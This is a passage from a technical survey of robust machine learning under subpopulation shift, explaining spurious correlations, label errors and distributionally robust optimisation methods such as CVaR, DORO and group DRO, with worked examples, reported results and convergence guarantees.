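The first attribute in the example is also spurious, because it agrees with the label in 1 − α of the data. Making the rare subclasses rarer strengthens this spurious correlation. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a more general result for a two-valued attribute that equals the label in a majority group and the opposite label in a minority group. If the labels are balanced in both groups and the majority has share ρ, the correlation between attribute and label is 2ρ − 1, or 0.9 when ρ is 95%. If training finds the model with the lowest average loss, raising ρ never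 reduces the minority's expected loss relative to the majority's.

However, the gap can stay the same, since a model class that can fit both groups perfectly from the core feature may have no gap at any ρ below one. The result therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

Having few examples can also create spurious attributes by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant feature that is present or absent with equal probability. The chance that it takes the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five examples and 1 in 512 for ten. Among 1,000 such independent features, about two would be constant across ten examples. Examples from the other class can expose some of these coincidences, but each additional example helps less, and severe imbalance causes other training problems.

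### Wrong labels

Labels can be worse for one group than for another. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

To measure the harm from labelling one group's positive cases as negative, researchers took 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute such as sex or age. For each combination, they trained ten classifiers on the original labels and ten after changing 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. They tested all of these classifiers on the original labels. They trained separate classifiers to identify the group from the image. The AUCs of these ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

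Where that AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the loss in the mislabelled group grew as the group became easier to identify. The law of total probability suggests why. If a is the group,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

If a model can tell from the image which group an example belongs to, it can learn a separate rule for that group, including from its wrong labels. Otherwise it learns one rule for both groups, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. A distinctive appearance therefore makes a subclass easier to find, but also makes the model more likely to learn that subclass's wrong labels.

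Mislabelled examples can also look like a small subclass with high loss. Sohoni and colleagues gave a fixed percentage of each subclass the wrong superclass label and tested their method, which clusters the data and applies group DRO to the clusters. It still beat ERM by three or four points on two datasets, as long as each superclass had fewer mislabelled examples than there were examples in its smallest subclass. Beyond that point, it becomes difficult to tell a real subclass from a collection of errors. They did not run this test on Waterbirds because its smallest subclass is so small.

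### What a difference in accuracy reveals

A developer without subclass labels could try to recover the subclasses from the model's features, the numbers it computes before its final answer. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model is more accurate on one subclass than on another in the same superclass, its features must at least partly separate the two. The model's answer depends only on the features, so if both subclasses had the same feature distribution, the model would be equally accurate on both.

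Suppose the two subclasses are equally large, and the model's accuracy is 90% on the first and 60% on the second. The first subclass then makes up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the examples the model gets right, and the second makes up 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of those it gets wrong. Guessing the first subclass when the model is right and the second when it is wrong would be correct 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With accuracies of 100% and 0%, the guess would always be correct.

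The guarantee is weaker for small gaps and rare subclasses. With subclass accuracies of 90% and 85%, the same guess succeeds only 52.5% of the time. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, and the model gets 60% of these and 98% of the others right, birds on land make up about half of the errors. That is far more than their 5% share of waterbirds, but the model still classifies most of them correctly.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that a clustering program will find the subclasses, because two distributions can differ but overlap too heavily to form distinct clumps. Even when Sohoni and colleagues could see distinct clumps by eye, k-means and similar methods often missed the small ones, which tend to be the subclasses that matter. How well the subclasses separate also depends on the type of network. On handwritten digits, a simple convolutional network (one built to detect local patterns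 in images) separated them well, but a plain fully connected network did not.

### Four ways the proportions can change

Yang and colleagues concentrate on failures caused by the make-up of the training data. They call a difference in group proportions between training and use subpopulation shift, and they distinguish four types. Photographs of waterbirds and landbirds can illustrate all four. In each case, the test photographs show both kinds of bird equally often on every background.

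| Type of shift | Training photographs |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land |
| Attribute imbalance | 95% of both kinds of bird are on land |
| Class imbalance | 95% of the birds are landbirds, with the same mix of backgrounds for both kinds |
| Attribute generalisation | No bird appears on snow, but snow appears in the test photographs |

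Real datasets can combine several types. Waterbirds has the first three. Bird type correlates with background, 77% of the training birds are landbirds, and 74% of the backgrounds are land.

Yang and colleagues connect the types to the model's prediction by splitting the input into core features and attributes a:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

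This analysis assumes that the first factor stays the same between training and use. A spurious correlation inflates the second factor, so a water background raises the probability of "waterbird". Class imbalance makes the third factor smaller for the rare class, which lowers that class's probability whatever the photograph shows.

Yang and colleagues also place attribute imbalance in the second factor. But if water is equally rare behind both kinds of bird, that factor equals one and the ideal prediction doesn't change. The harm must then come from having few water photographs to learn from. Their benchmark results fit this reading. Rebalancing only the data used to train the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but didn't raise it under attribute imbalance.

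### Matching the remedy to the cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) advises developers to analyse errors and look for the cause before choosing a remedy, although they often lack the annotations to confirm it. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, so statistics alone may not identify the cause, and someone has to know how the data were produced.

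If the cause is imbalance, changing the training objective can help. Reweighting or group DRO gives more influence to the rare subclass, including examples in which a spurious attribute predicts the wrong label. The other option is to collect more data from that subclass. *Representation Matters* (2021) found that subgroups' shares of the training data strongly affect performance on them.

The groups need not have equal shares of the training data. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 117,649 mixes of training data in a two-attribute Gaussian model similar to that of Sohoni and colleagues. They scored each mix by the plain average of the four group accuracies. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reached about 91.8% or more. Because the classes overlap in this model, no mix can exceed 92.1%, and the remaining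 7.9% error is inherent hardness.

Reweighting cannot help when an attribute is missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight. If the training photographs of birds contain no snow, for example, developers need to add some that do, or use a model that relies on the bird alone. If a subclass is inherently hard to classify, they need a more expressive model or more informative inputs, such as CT scans instead of X-rays. Group DRO can move errors from one subclass to another, but it cannot reduce the worst subclass error below H.

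Wrong labels need correcting, and giving them extra weight can make them more harmful. In MURA, many joints with degenerative disease are labelled normal. A developer who responded to the low score on degenerative disease by increasing the weight on those cases would train the network more strongly to call many diseased joints normal.

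## Distributionally robust optimisation and the choice of worst case

With reweighting, a developer fixes the weight of each group before training starts. DRO leaves the weights open. Training searches for the data distribution, within limits that the developer sets, on which the current model has the highest loss, and then adjusts the model to lower that loss. In the notation of Sagawa and colleagues, the objective is

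$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The set 𝒬 is the uncertainty set. For fixed parameters θ, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss on any distribution in 𝒬, and the outer minimisation finds the θ that makes this loss as low as possible. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as in ERM. If 𝒬 contains every possible reweighting of the training examples, the objective is the highest loss on any one example. Useful choices of 𝒬 lie between these extremes, so most of the debate about DRO concerns what 𝒬 should contain.

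### From stock levels to classifiers

The same objective applies to decisions that involve no classifier. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give the example of a firm deciding how much stock to hold. Its records contain few periods of high demand, but running out during one is very expensive. The stock level that performs best on average across those records may therefore be a poor choice.

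Several fields arrived at similar ideas. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention control engineers who designed controllers for the worst case within a range of possible dynamics, and economists who studied agents that assume their own model is wrong. The uncertainty set that machine learning researchers went on to study most contains all distributions within a certain divergence of the data distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, credit it to Bagnell (2005), who was writing about supervised learning, and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013), who published in an operations research journal.

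Some of this literature uses a small uncertainty set around the sample to get a confidence bound on the ordinary average loss, since a sample never matches its source exactly. That set can shrink as the sample grows, but a set meant to protect subgroups has to stay the same size, because more data from the same source doesn't make a rare group any less rare.

### What each uncertainty set covers

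A divergence ball contains every distribution Q whose divergence from the data distribution P is at most ρ. The usual measure is an f-divergence,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] \le \rho$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the weight of an example. A divergence ball therefore covers changes in how common different kinds of example are, but it can't give any weight to a kind that never occurs in the data.

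A Wasserstein ball allows examples to move. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')\big]$$

Here π runs over all ways of pairing examples from P with examples from Q. Distributions in such a ball can include slightly altered inputs that are missing from the training data, and Hu and colleagues note that training on the ball can protect a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst case is hard to compute except in special settings. One such setting is linear models with suitable losses, where the worst case over the ball equals the average training loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, so DRO amounts to a kind of regularisation.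 Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) use this known result in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*.

Of the remaining two sets, one limits the weight of each example separately, which gives CVaR, and the other contains all mixtures of given groups, which defines group DRO. The table shows all four sets applied to Waterbirds.

| Uncertainty set | What it contains | Covers, for example | Leaves out, for example |
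|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence ball | Reweightings of the data within a total limit ρ | More waterbirds on land, with or without group labels | Birds on snow |
| CVaR | Reweightings that multiply no example's weight by more than 1/α | Any subset with at least a share α of the data | Smaller subsets, birds on snow |
| Wasserstein ball | Data whose examples have moved a limited average distance | Slightly different lighting in every photograph | A large change in the mix of backgrounds |
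| Mixtures of groups | The given groups in any proportions | Only waterbirds on land | More gulls among the waterbirds on water |

Chen and colleagues prove that CVaR minimisation and group DRO are both special cases of one formulation, based on a distance between distributions over different spaces. The result does not give developers a rule for choosing between the two methods.

### Conditional value at risk

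CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. As a worst case over distributions, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \max_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;:\; \frac{dQ}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}$$

where Z stands for an example (x, y). The highest loss comes from raising the weight of the worst examples to the limit of 1/α until they use up all the probability. Duchi and Namkoong also give the dual form, which replaces the maximum over distributions with a minimum over a single number η:

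$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_{+}\big]\right\}$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The best η is a loss threshold that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest, so examples below it have no influence. The dual form is convenient because it makes training an ordinary minimisation over θ and η together.

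If nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.0, the mean loss is (0.9 + 2.0)/10 = 0.29. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, (2.0 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05. The dual form gives the same result at η = 0.1, where only one example exceeds the threshold: 0.1 + (1/0.2) × (1.9/10) = 1.05. CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 1 and the largest loss, 2.0, at α = 0.1.

CVaR limits the loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Suppose a group g has share α_g ≥ α. Looking at that group alone multiplies the weight of its members by 1/α_g, which is no more than 1/α. The group's own distribution is therefore one of those over which CVaR takes the maximum, and so

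$$\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) \qquad \text{whenever } \alpha_g \ge \alpha$$

In the example, no pair among the ten can have an average loss above 1.05. The developer only has to decide how small a group to protect, and does not need to know which examples belong to which group or how many groups there are.

A chi-square ball can give a similar but looser guarantee. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss of the worst group is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-square worst case at the radius used in the paper. In terms of the divergence defined above, that radius is (1/α − 1)², or 16 for α = 0.2. A ball this large contains every reweighting of the ten examples, including the one that puts all the weight on the worst example, so the bound rises from 1.05 to 2.0. A radius of 1/α − 1 = 4 would be enough to include every distribution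 that CVaR maximises over, and it gives a bound of 1.43.

### When a badly served minority leaves

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a chi-square ball for a problem that develops over time. A company retrains its model regularly on data from its current users. People whom the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next round. If λ_k is the expected number of users in group k, R_k the group's average loss, ν(R_k) the share who stay and b_k the number of newcomers, then

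$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Under ERM this process can turn a fair model into an unfair one. Suppose a service learns a single number, and its users form two equally large groups whose ideal values are −1 and 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and the chance of staying is e^(−loss). ERM picks the average, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If one group gains a few users by chance, the average moves towards that group's ideal, so more of its users stay and more of the other group leave. According to the equation, a small excess of δ users becomes 3δ/e, or about 1.10δ, after one round, and continues to grow. The only other values at which the process can settle are the two groups' ideals.

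DRO without group labels counters this by limiting the loss on every group whose share exceeds a minimum. If the limit is low enough, each group keeps enough members to stay above that minimum, so the same guarantee holds in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove this under conditions that they admit are hard to check in practice. They also simulated a classifier for two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. In most runs under ERM, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds, whereas its accuracy stayed at about 80% under DRO.

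They then tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets using one system, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight fall for the majority. These figures are weaker evidence than a live trial would provide, because the experiment assigned crowdworkers to a dialect regardless of their background and nobody actually left a service.

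Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminal justice or admissions. The method protects whichever minority of the data has the highest losses, which may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

### Uniform performance and its price

Duchi and Namkoong use the term uniform performance for a loss that stays fairly low across nearly all inputs, including the hard ones. In one experiment, they replaced up to 10% of a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed digits, without marking which were which, and trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network. With 10% typed digits, the error rate on typed test digits was 2.1% for ERM and 0.6% for chi-square DRO. With 1% typed digits, it was 6.0% for ERM and 5.2% for DRO. DRO raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points.

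When the training set contained no typed digits, DRO only reduced the error from 17.4% to 16.8%, and it increased the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%. This fits the limits of a divergence ball, since there were no typed digits to reweight.

Duchi and Namkoong also trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds from 100 photographs of each, counting an answer as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% under ERM to 17% under DRO, and overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. They suspect that DRO was also acting as a regulariser, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the gain on hard breeds came from the extra weight DRO puts on high losses.

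Uniform performance can require more data because the worst case may depend on events so rare that a sample contains few of them. For chi-square DRO with n examples, the estimation error in Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For one of the larger divergence balls they study, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as many. They prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

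They leave open how best to choose the uncertainty set, but suggest a practical way to tune it. The developer sorts the training data by label value, divides it into five equal parts, holds out a fifth of each part, and keeps the setting with the lowest loss on whichever held-out set it does worst on. In simulations this gave good results on hidden groups, although the five parts were only stand-ins for them.

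### The objection from zero-one loss

Developers train classifiers on a continuous loss but usually judge them by their error rate, which is the average zero-one loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Hu and colleagues prove that on this loss, DRO over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM does.

CVaR shows why. Suppose a classifier has an error rate e. If e is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of errors, and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller, the worst fraction contains all the errors and some correct answers, so the average is e/α. Altogether,

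$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 0.2, error rates of 5% and 10% give CVaRs of 0.25 and 0.5. A lower error rate always gives a lower CVaR, except that all classifiers with an error rate of 20% or more have a CVaR of 1. CVaR doesn't depend on which examples a classifier gets wrong.

This can favour the classifier that fails a minority. Imagine a group with 5% of the data, and two classifiers.

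| Classifier | Where its errors fall | Overall error | Error on the group | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Evenly over all data | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| B | Only in the group | 4% | 80% | 80% |

Minimising CVaR selects B, as ERM does, although B misclassifies four out of five members of the group. The CVaR guarantee still holds for both classifiers, because neither has a group error above its CVaR. But for A, the bound comes from an artificial subset of all the errors and nothing else, the same kind of subset that a definition of hidden stratification has to exclude.

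In reply to this result, Hashimoto and colleagues accept that the bound can be loose for zero-one loss, but note that it remains valid and becomes tight when all members of a group have the same loss. Training also uses a continuous loss, on which DRO can produce a different classifier, as the results on typed digits show. Hu and colleagues also prove two theorems about continuous losses. The first is that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO again has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. The second is that, for ordinary models with a single numerical output, any solution that DRO training reaches is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss function, one that penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss can change a limited model's predictions, but it does not use group information.

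Hu and colleagues therefore propose that DRO should reweight known categories of data rather than single examples. For the chi-square divergence and a small radius ρ, the worst-case error becomes

$$R_{\text{cat}} = R + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2}$$

where R is the overall error, and R_z and p(z) are the error and share of category z. The second term is zero when all categories have the same error. With ρ = 0.5, and the group and the rest of the data as the two categories, A scores 5% and B about 16%, so the preference now goes to A.

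They tested this on four datasets by merging the original classes into broader ones and treating the originals as subclasses. The table shows the error under the worst change in subclass proportions within a fixed limit, with the ordinary error in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO over examples | DRO over subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20newsgroups | 35.6% (19.0%) | 37.8% (20.6%) | 31.1% (23.3%) |
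| Satimage | 62.1% (36.4%) | 66.2% (44.2%) | 50.5% (40.7%) |
| Letter | 52.1% (17.5%) | 60.1% (28.0%) | 43.0% (34.2%) |
| MNIST | 22.6% (13.3%) | 23.2% (13.7%) | 19.9% (17.3%) |

DRO over single examples had higher ordinary and worst-case error than ERM in every case. DRO over subclasses had the lowest worst-case error, but always increased the ordinary error and nearly doubled it on the Letter dataset. All the models were linear, so the results don't show how neural networks behave.

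### The objection from outliers

The worst fraction of the data may consist of mistakes rather than a neglected group. In the ten-loss example, CVaR at α = 0.2 raises the weight of the data point with loss 2.0 from 10% to 50%. The developer wants this if the point belongs to a poorly served minority, but if its label is wrong, half of the training effort goes into learning an error. When a share ε of the data is bad and has the highest losses, it receives ε/α of the total weight, so 2% bad data gets 20% of the weight at α = 0.1. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

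Zhai and colleagues examined the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated strongly during training. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining data. This procedure may also remove hard but correct examples, so it can't show that bad data alone caused the low accuracy and instability. In a more direct test, they reversed 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset, which hardly affected ERM but substantially harmed both DRO methods.

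Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), ignores the very worst examples and applies DRO to the rest. For each small batch of training data, the program

1. computes the loss of every example and sorts them,
2. sets aside the fraction ε with the highest losses,
3. calculates the CVaR or chi-square worst case over the remaining examples, and
4. updates the model to reduce it.

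An example that the program sets aside in one batch can count again later if its loss has fallen. The table gives accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups, with 95% confidence intervals. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
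| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO scores higher than plain DRO in each comparison, but several of the intervals overlap. The improvement over ERM is large only on CelebA, where plain DRO already provided most of it. Chi-square DORO's average accuracy on CelebA was 82.2%, compared with 95.0% for ERM. DORO also made training on CelebA steadier, although worst-group accuracy under CVaR DORO still varied about twice as much from one pass through the data to the next as it did under ERM.

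These scores also depend on group labels. Zhai and colleagues trained without them, but used labelled validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to choose without labels. The best α on CelebA was about 0.25, far above the smallest group's share of 0.008, so knowing that share would not have been enough to choose α.

Trimming assumes that bad examples have higher losses than the members of any group worth protecting. In the ten-example case, DORO with ε = 0.1 discards the loss of 2.0 and reports a CVaR of 0.1, whether or not that example was genuine. In several of the CelebA runs ε was 1%, more than the share of the smallest group, so the program could in principle have set aside that whole group. The theoretical guarantee is correspondingly weak. Zhai and colleagues bound the loss of the worst group by the larger of two terms, three times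 the DORO version of CVaR and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, this is about 3σ, and the bound can't go any lower however well the model does.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) replaces the strict worst case with a smoother aversion to uncertainty, finds that this still tends to overemphasise outliers, and adopts trimming in the style of DORO. Li and colleagues argue that a method should treat contamination of the training data separately from changes after training. They also warn that divergence balls may amplify outliers even in methods designed to resist them. For a Wasserstein ball, they give an efficient algorithm with error of order √ε when an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the training data. Their guarantee covers linear models with convex losses.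 It doesn't answer the question that Hashimoto and colleagues asked, because a Wasserstein ball is designed for altered inputs rather than neglected subgroups.

### Why the worst case needs groups

Both objections arise because a divergence ball or CVaR can change the weight of each example separately. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for implausible distributions. Groups restrict the possible worst cases because the weights of all examples in a group must rise or fall together.

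On Waterbirds, for example, suppose α is set to the fraction of training images that show waterbirds on land, of which there are 56. CVaR then puts 1/56 of the total weight on each of the 56 images with the highest losses, whatever their group. Group DRO can also give a waterbird on land 1/56 of the weight, but only if it gives the other 55 the same. It can't give a blurred photograph of a landbird on land more than 1/3,498, because that image shares its group's weight equally with 3,497 others.

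This protection is weaker against wrong labels, because the label helps to define the group. If 1% of the landbirds on land were labelled "waterbird", about 35 images would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 38% of that group. Group DRO would then give these mislabelled images a large weight. The groups must also match the changes that will occur, and Hu and colleagues leave the user to supply the groups, for instance from subclass labels or from when and where the data were collected.

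## Group DRO: the objective and the algorithm

Group DRO requires the developer to name the groups before training starts. Sagawa and colleagues define each group as a combination of label and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

### From mixtures to the worst group

The derivation assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of m group distributions P₁, …, P_m. The uncertainty set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

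$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1\Big\}$$

Write L_g(θ) for the expected loss on group g. The expected loss on a mixture is then Σ q_g L_g(θ), which is linear in the weights q. It is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore a maximum over m numbers:

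$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

In training, the average loss over a group's training examples replaces L_g. The objective does not depend on group size, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label g, but that g is unavailable at test time, so the model has to classify a bird from the photograph alone. The labels need not match the spurious attribute exactly. In one experiment on CelebA, they replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct attribute and 37.8% for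 ERM.

### How training updates the weights

A simple way to minimise the largest group loss is to train on the worst group at every step. Oren and colleagues (2019) used such an algorithm for language models, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. A loss measured on a few examples is noisy, so the group chosen as worst can change from step to step.

The dual form that works for CVaR doesn't help either. For groups, it contains the positive part of a group's average loss minus a threshold, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. If the group's average loss equals the threshold, the positive part is zero, but an estimate from single examples is too high because losses above the threshold contribute a positive amount and losses below it contribute nothing.

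Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight for every group and change the weights gradually. The weights start out equal. At each step, the program

1. picks a group g at random, with equal probability for each, and draws a training example from it,
2. computes the example's loss ℓ and multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size,
3. divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and
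4. moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces ℓ, with the length of the step multiplied by q_g.

In practice the program processes a batch of examples at a time. If the batch contains every group, and ℓ_g is the average loss on group g in the batch, the second and third steps become

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\,\exp(\eta_q\,\ell_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\exp(\eta_q\,\ell_{g'})}$$

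Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.5, and the step size is 0.1. The update multiplies the weights by exp(0.02) = 1.020 and exp(0.15) = 1.162, then divides them by their sum, which gives about 0.47 and 0.53. A single update hardly changes the training, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 79% of the weight after ten updates and more than 99% after 50. Normally, the extra weight makes the model improve on the second group, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

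The extra work is small. Sagawa and colleagues report that a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

The way batches are sampled can matter more than the formula. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) apply the update to lung scans in batches of eight and count a group's loss as zero when the batch contains none of its members. One of their eight groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five of the 734 training scans. If batches are drawn at random, about 95% contain no scan from this group, and each of these lowers the group's weight relative to the groups that are present. For its weight to keep pace with that of the 125 women with adenocarcinoma, its loss would have to be about 15 times theirs. Drawing each group with equal probability, as in the original algorithm, avoids this problem.

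### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. Linear classifiers with the logistic loss are an example. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over all T steps, and let ε_T be the amount by which its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable. Then

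$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}$$

The constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters (B_Θ), the steepness of the loss (B_∇) and the loss itself (B_ℓ). Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The guarantee's main condition is that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of neural networks. The guarantee also applies to the average of the parameters across all training steps, whereas developers normally keep the parameters from a single step. Sagawa and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works well on neural networks.

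Theory also exists for the non-convex case, and *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) includes group DRO among its applications. Results on such problems often guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change brings an immediate improvement. This point can still be far from the best model.

### How many examples the guarantee requires

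Each step uses one example, so the bound also implies that the algorithm needs on the order of m²(log m)/ε² examples to reach an error of ε with m groups. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduce this to m(log m)/ε². Soma and colleagues (2022) had already shown that any method needs at least on the order of m/ε² examples, so no method can do much better.

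Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra factor of m to noise. An example from one random group gives no information about the others, so Sagawa and colleagues' proof multiplies the example's loss by m to make the estimate correct on average, which also makes the estimates vary widely. The simplest remedy is to draw one example from every group at each step. Zhang and colleagues also give a method that needs only one example per step and treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the chosen option's result.

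A stronger result concerns how the cost of the groups combines with the cost of learning itself. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, which won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference, show that n groups need about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(D + n\log\frac{n}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples, where D measures the size of the set of possible models and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The first term is the cost of learning from a single distribution. The groups add to that cost, whereas in methods that fix the number of examples per group in advance they multiply it.

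The saving comes from a difference in what the two updates need. Updating the model requires only an example from the current mixture of groups. Updating the weights requires an example from every group, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that the program can reuse those examples at later steps.

Zhang and colleagues object that this analysis has "subtle dependency issues", which can arise when an algorithm reuses examples that influenced its earlier choices. A February 2023 revision of the 2022 paper corrects what its record describes as a minor mistake in a lemma. The additive form no longer depends on that one proof. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025), a series of papers has established that the optimal number of examples for k groups is (d + k)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the model class.

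The algorithms in that series repeatedly choose which group to sample next, which is inconvenient if each choice means recruiting more patients or ordering more labels. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao's algorithm uses a near-optimal number of examples in about √k rounds of sampling.

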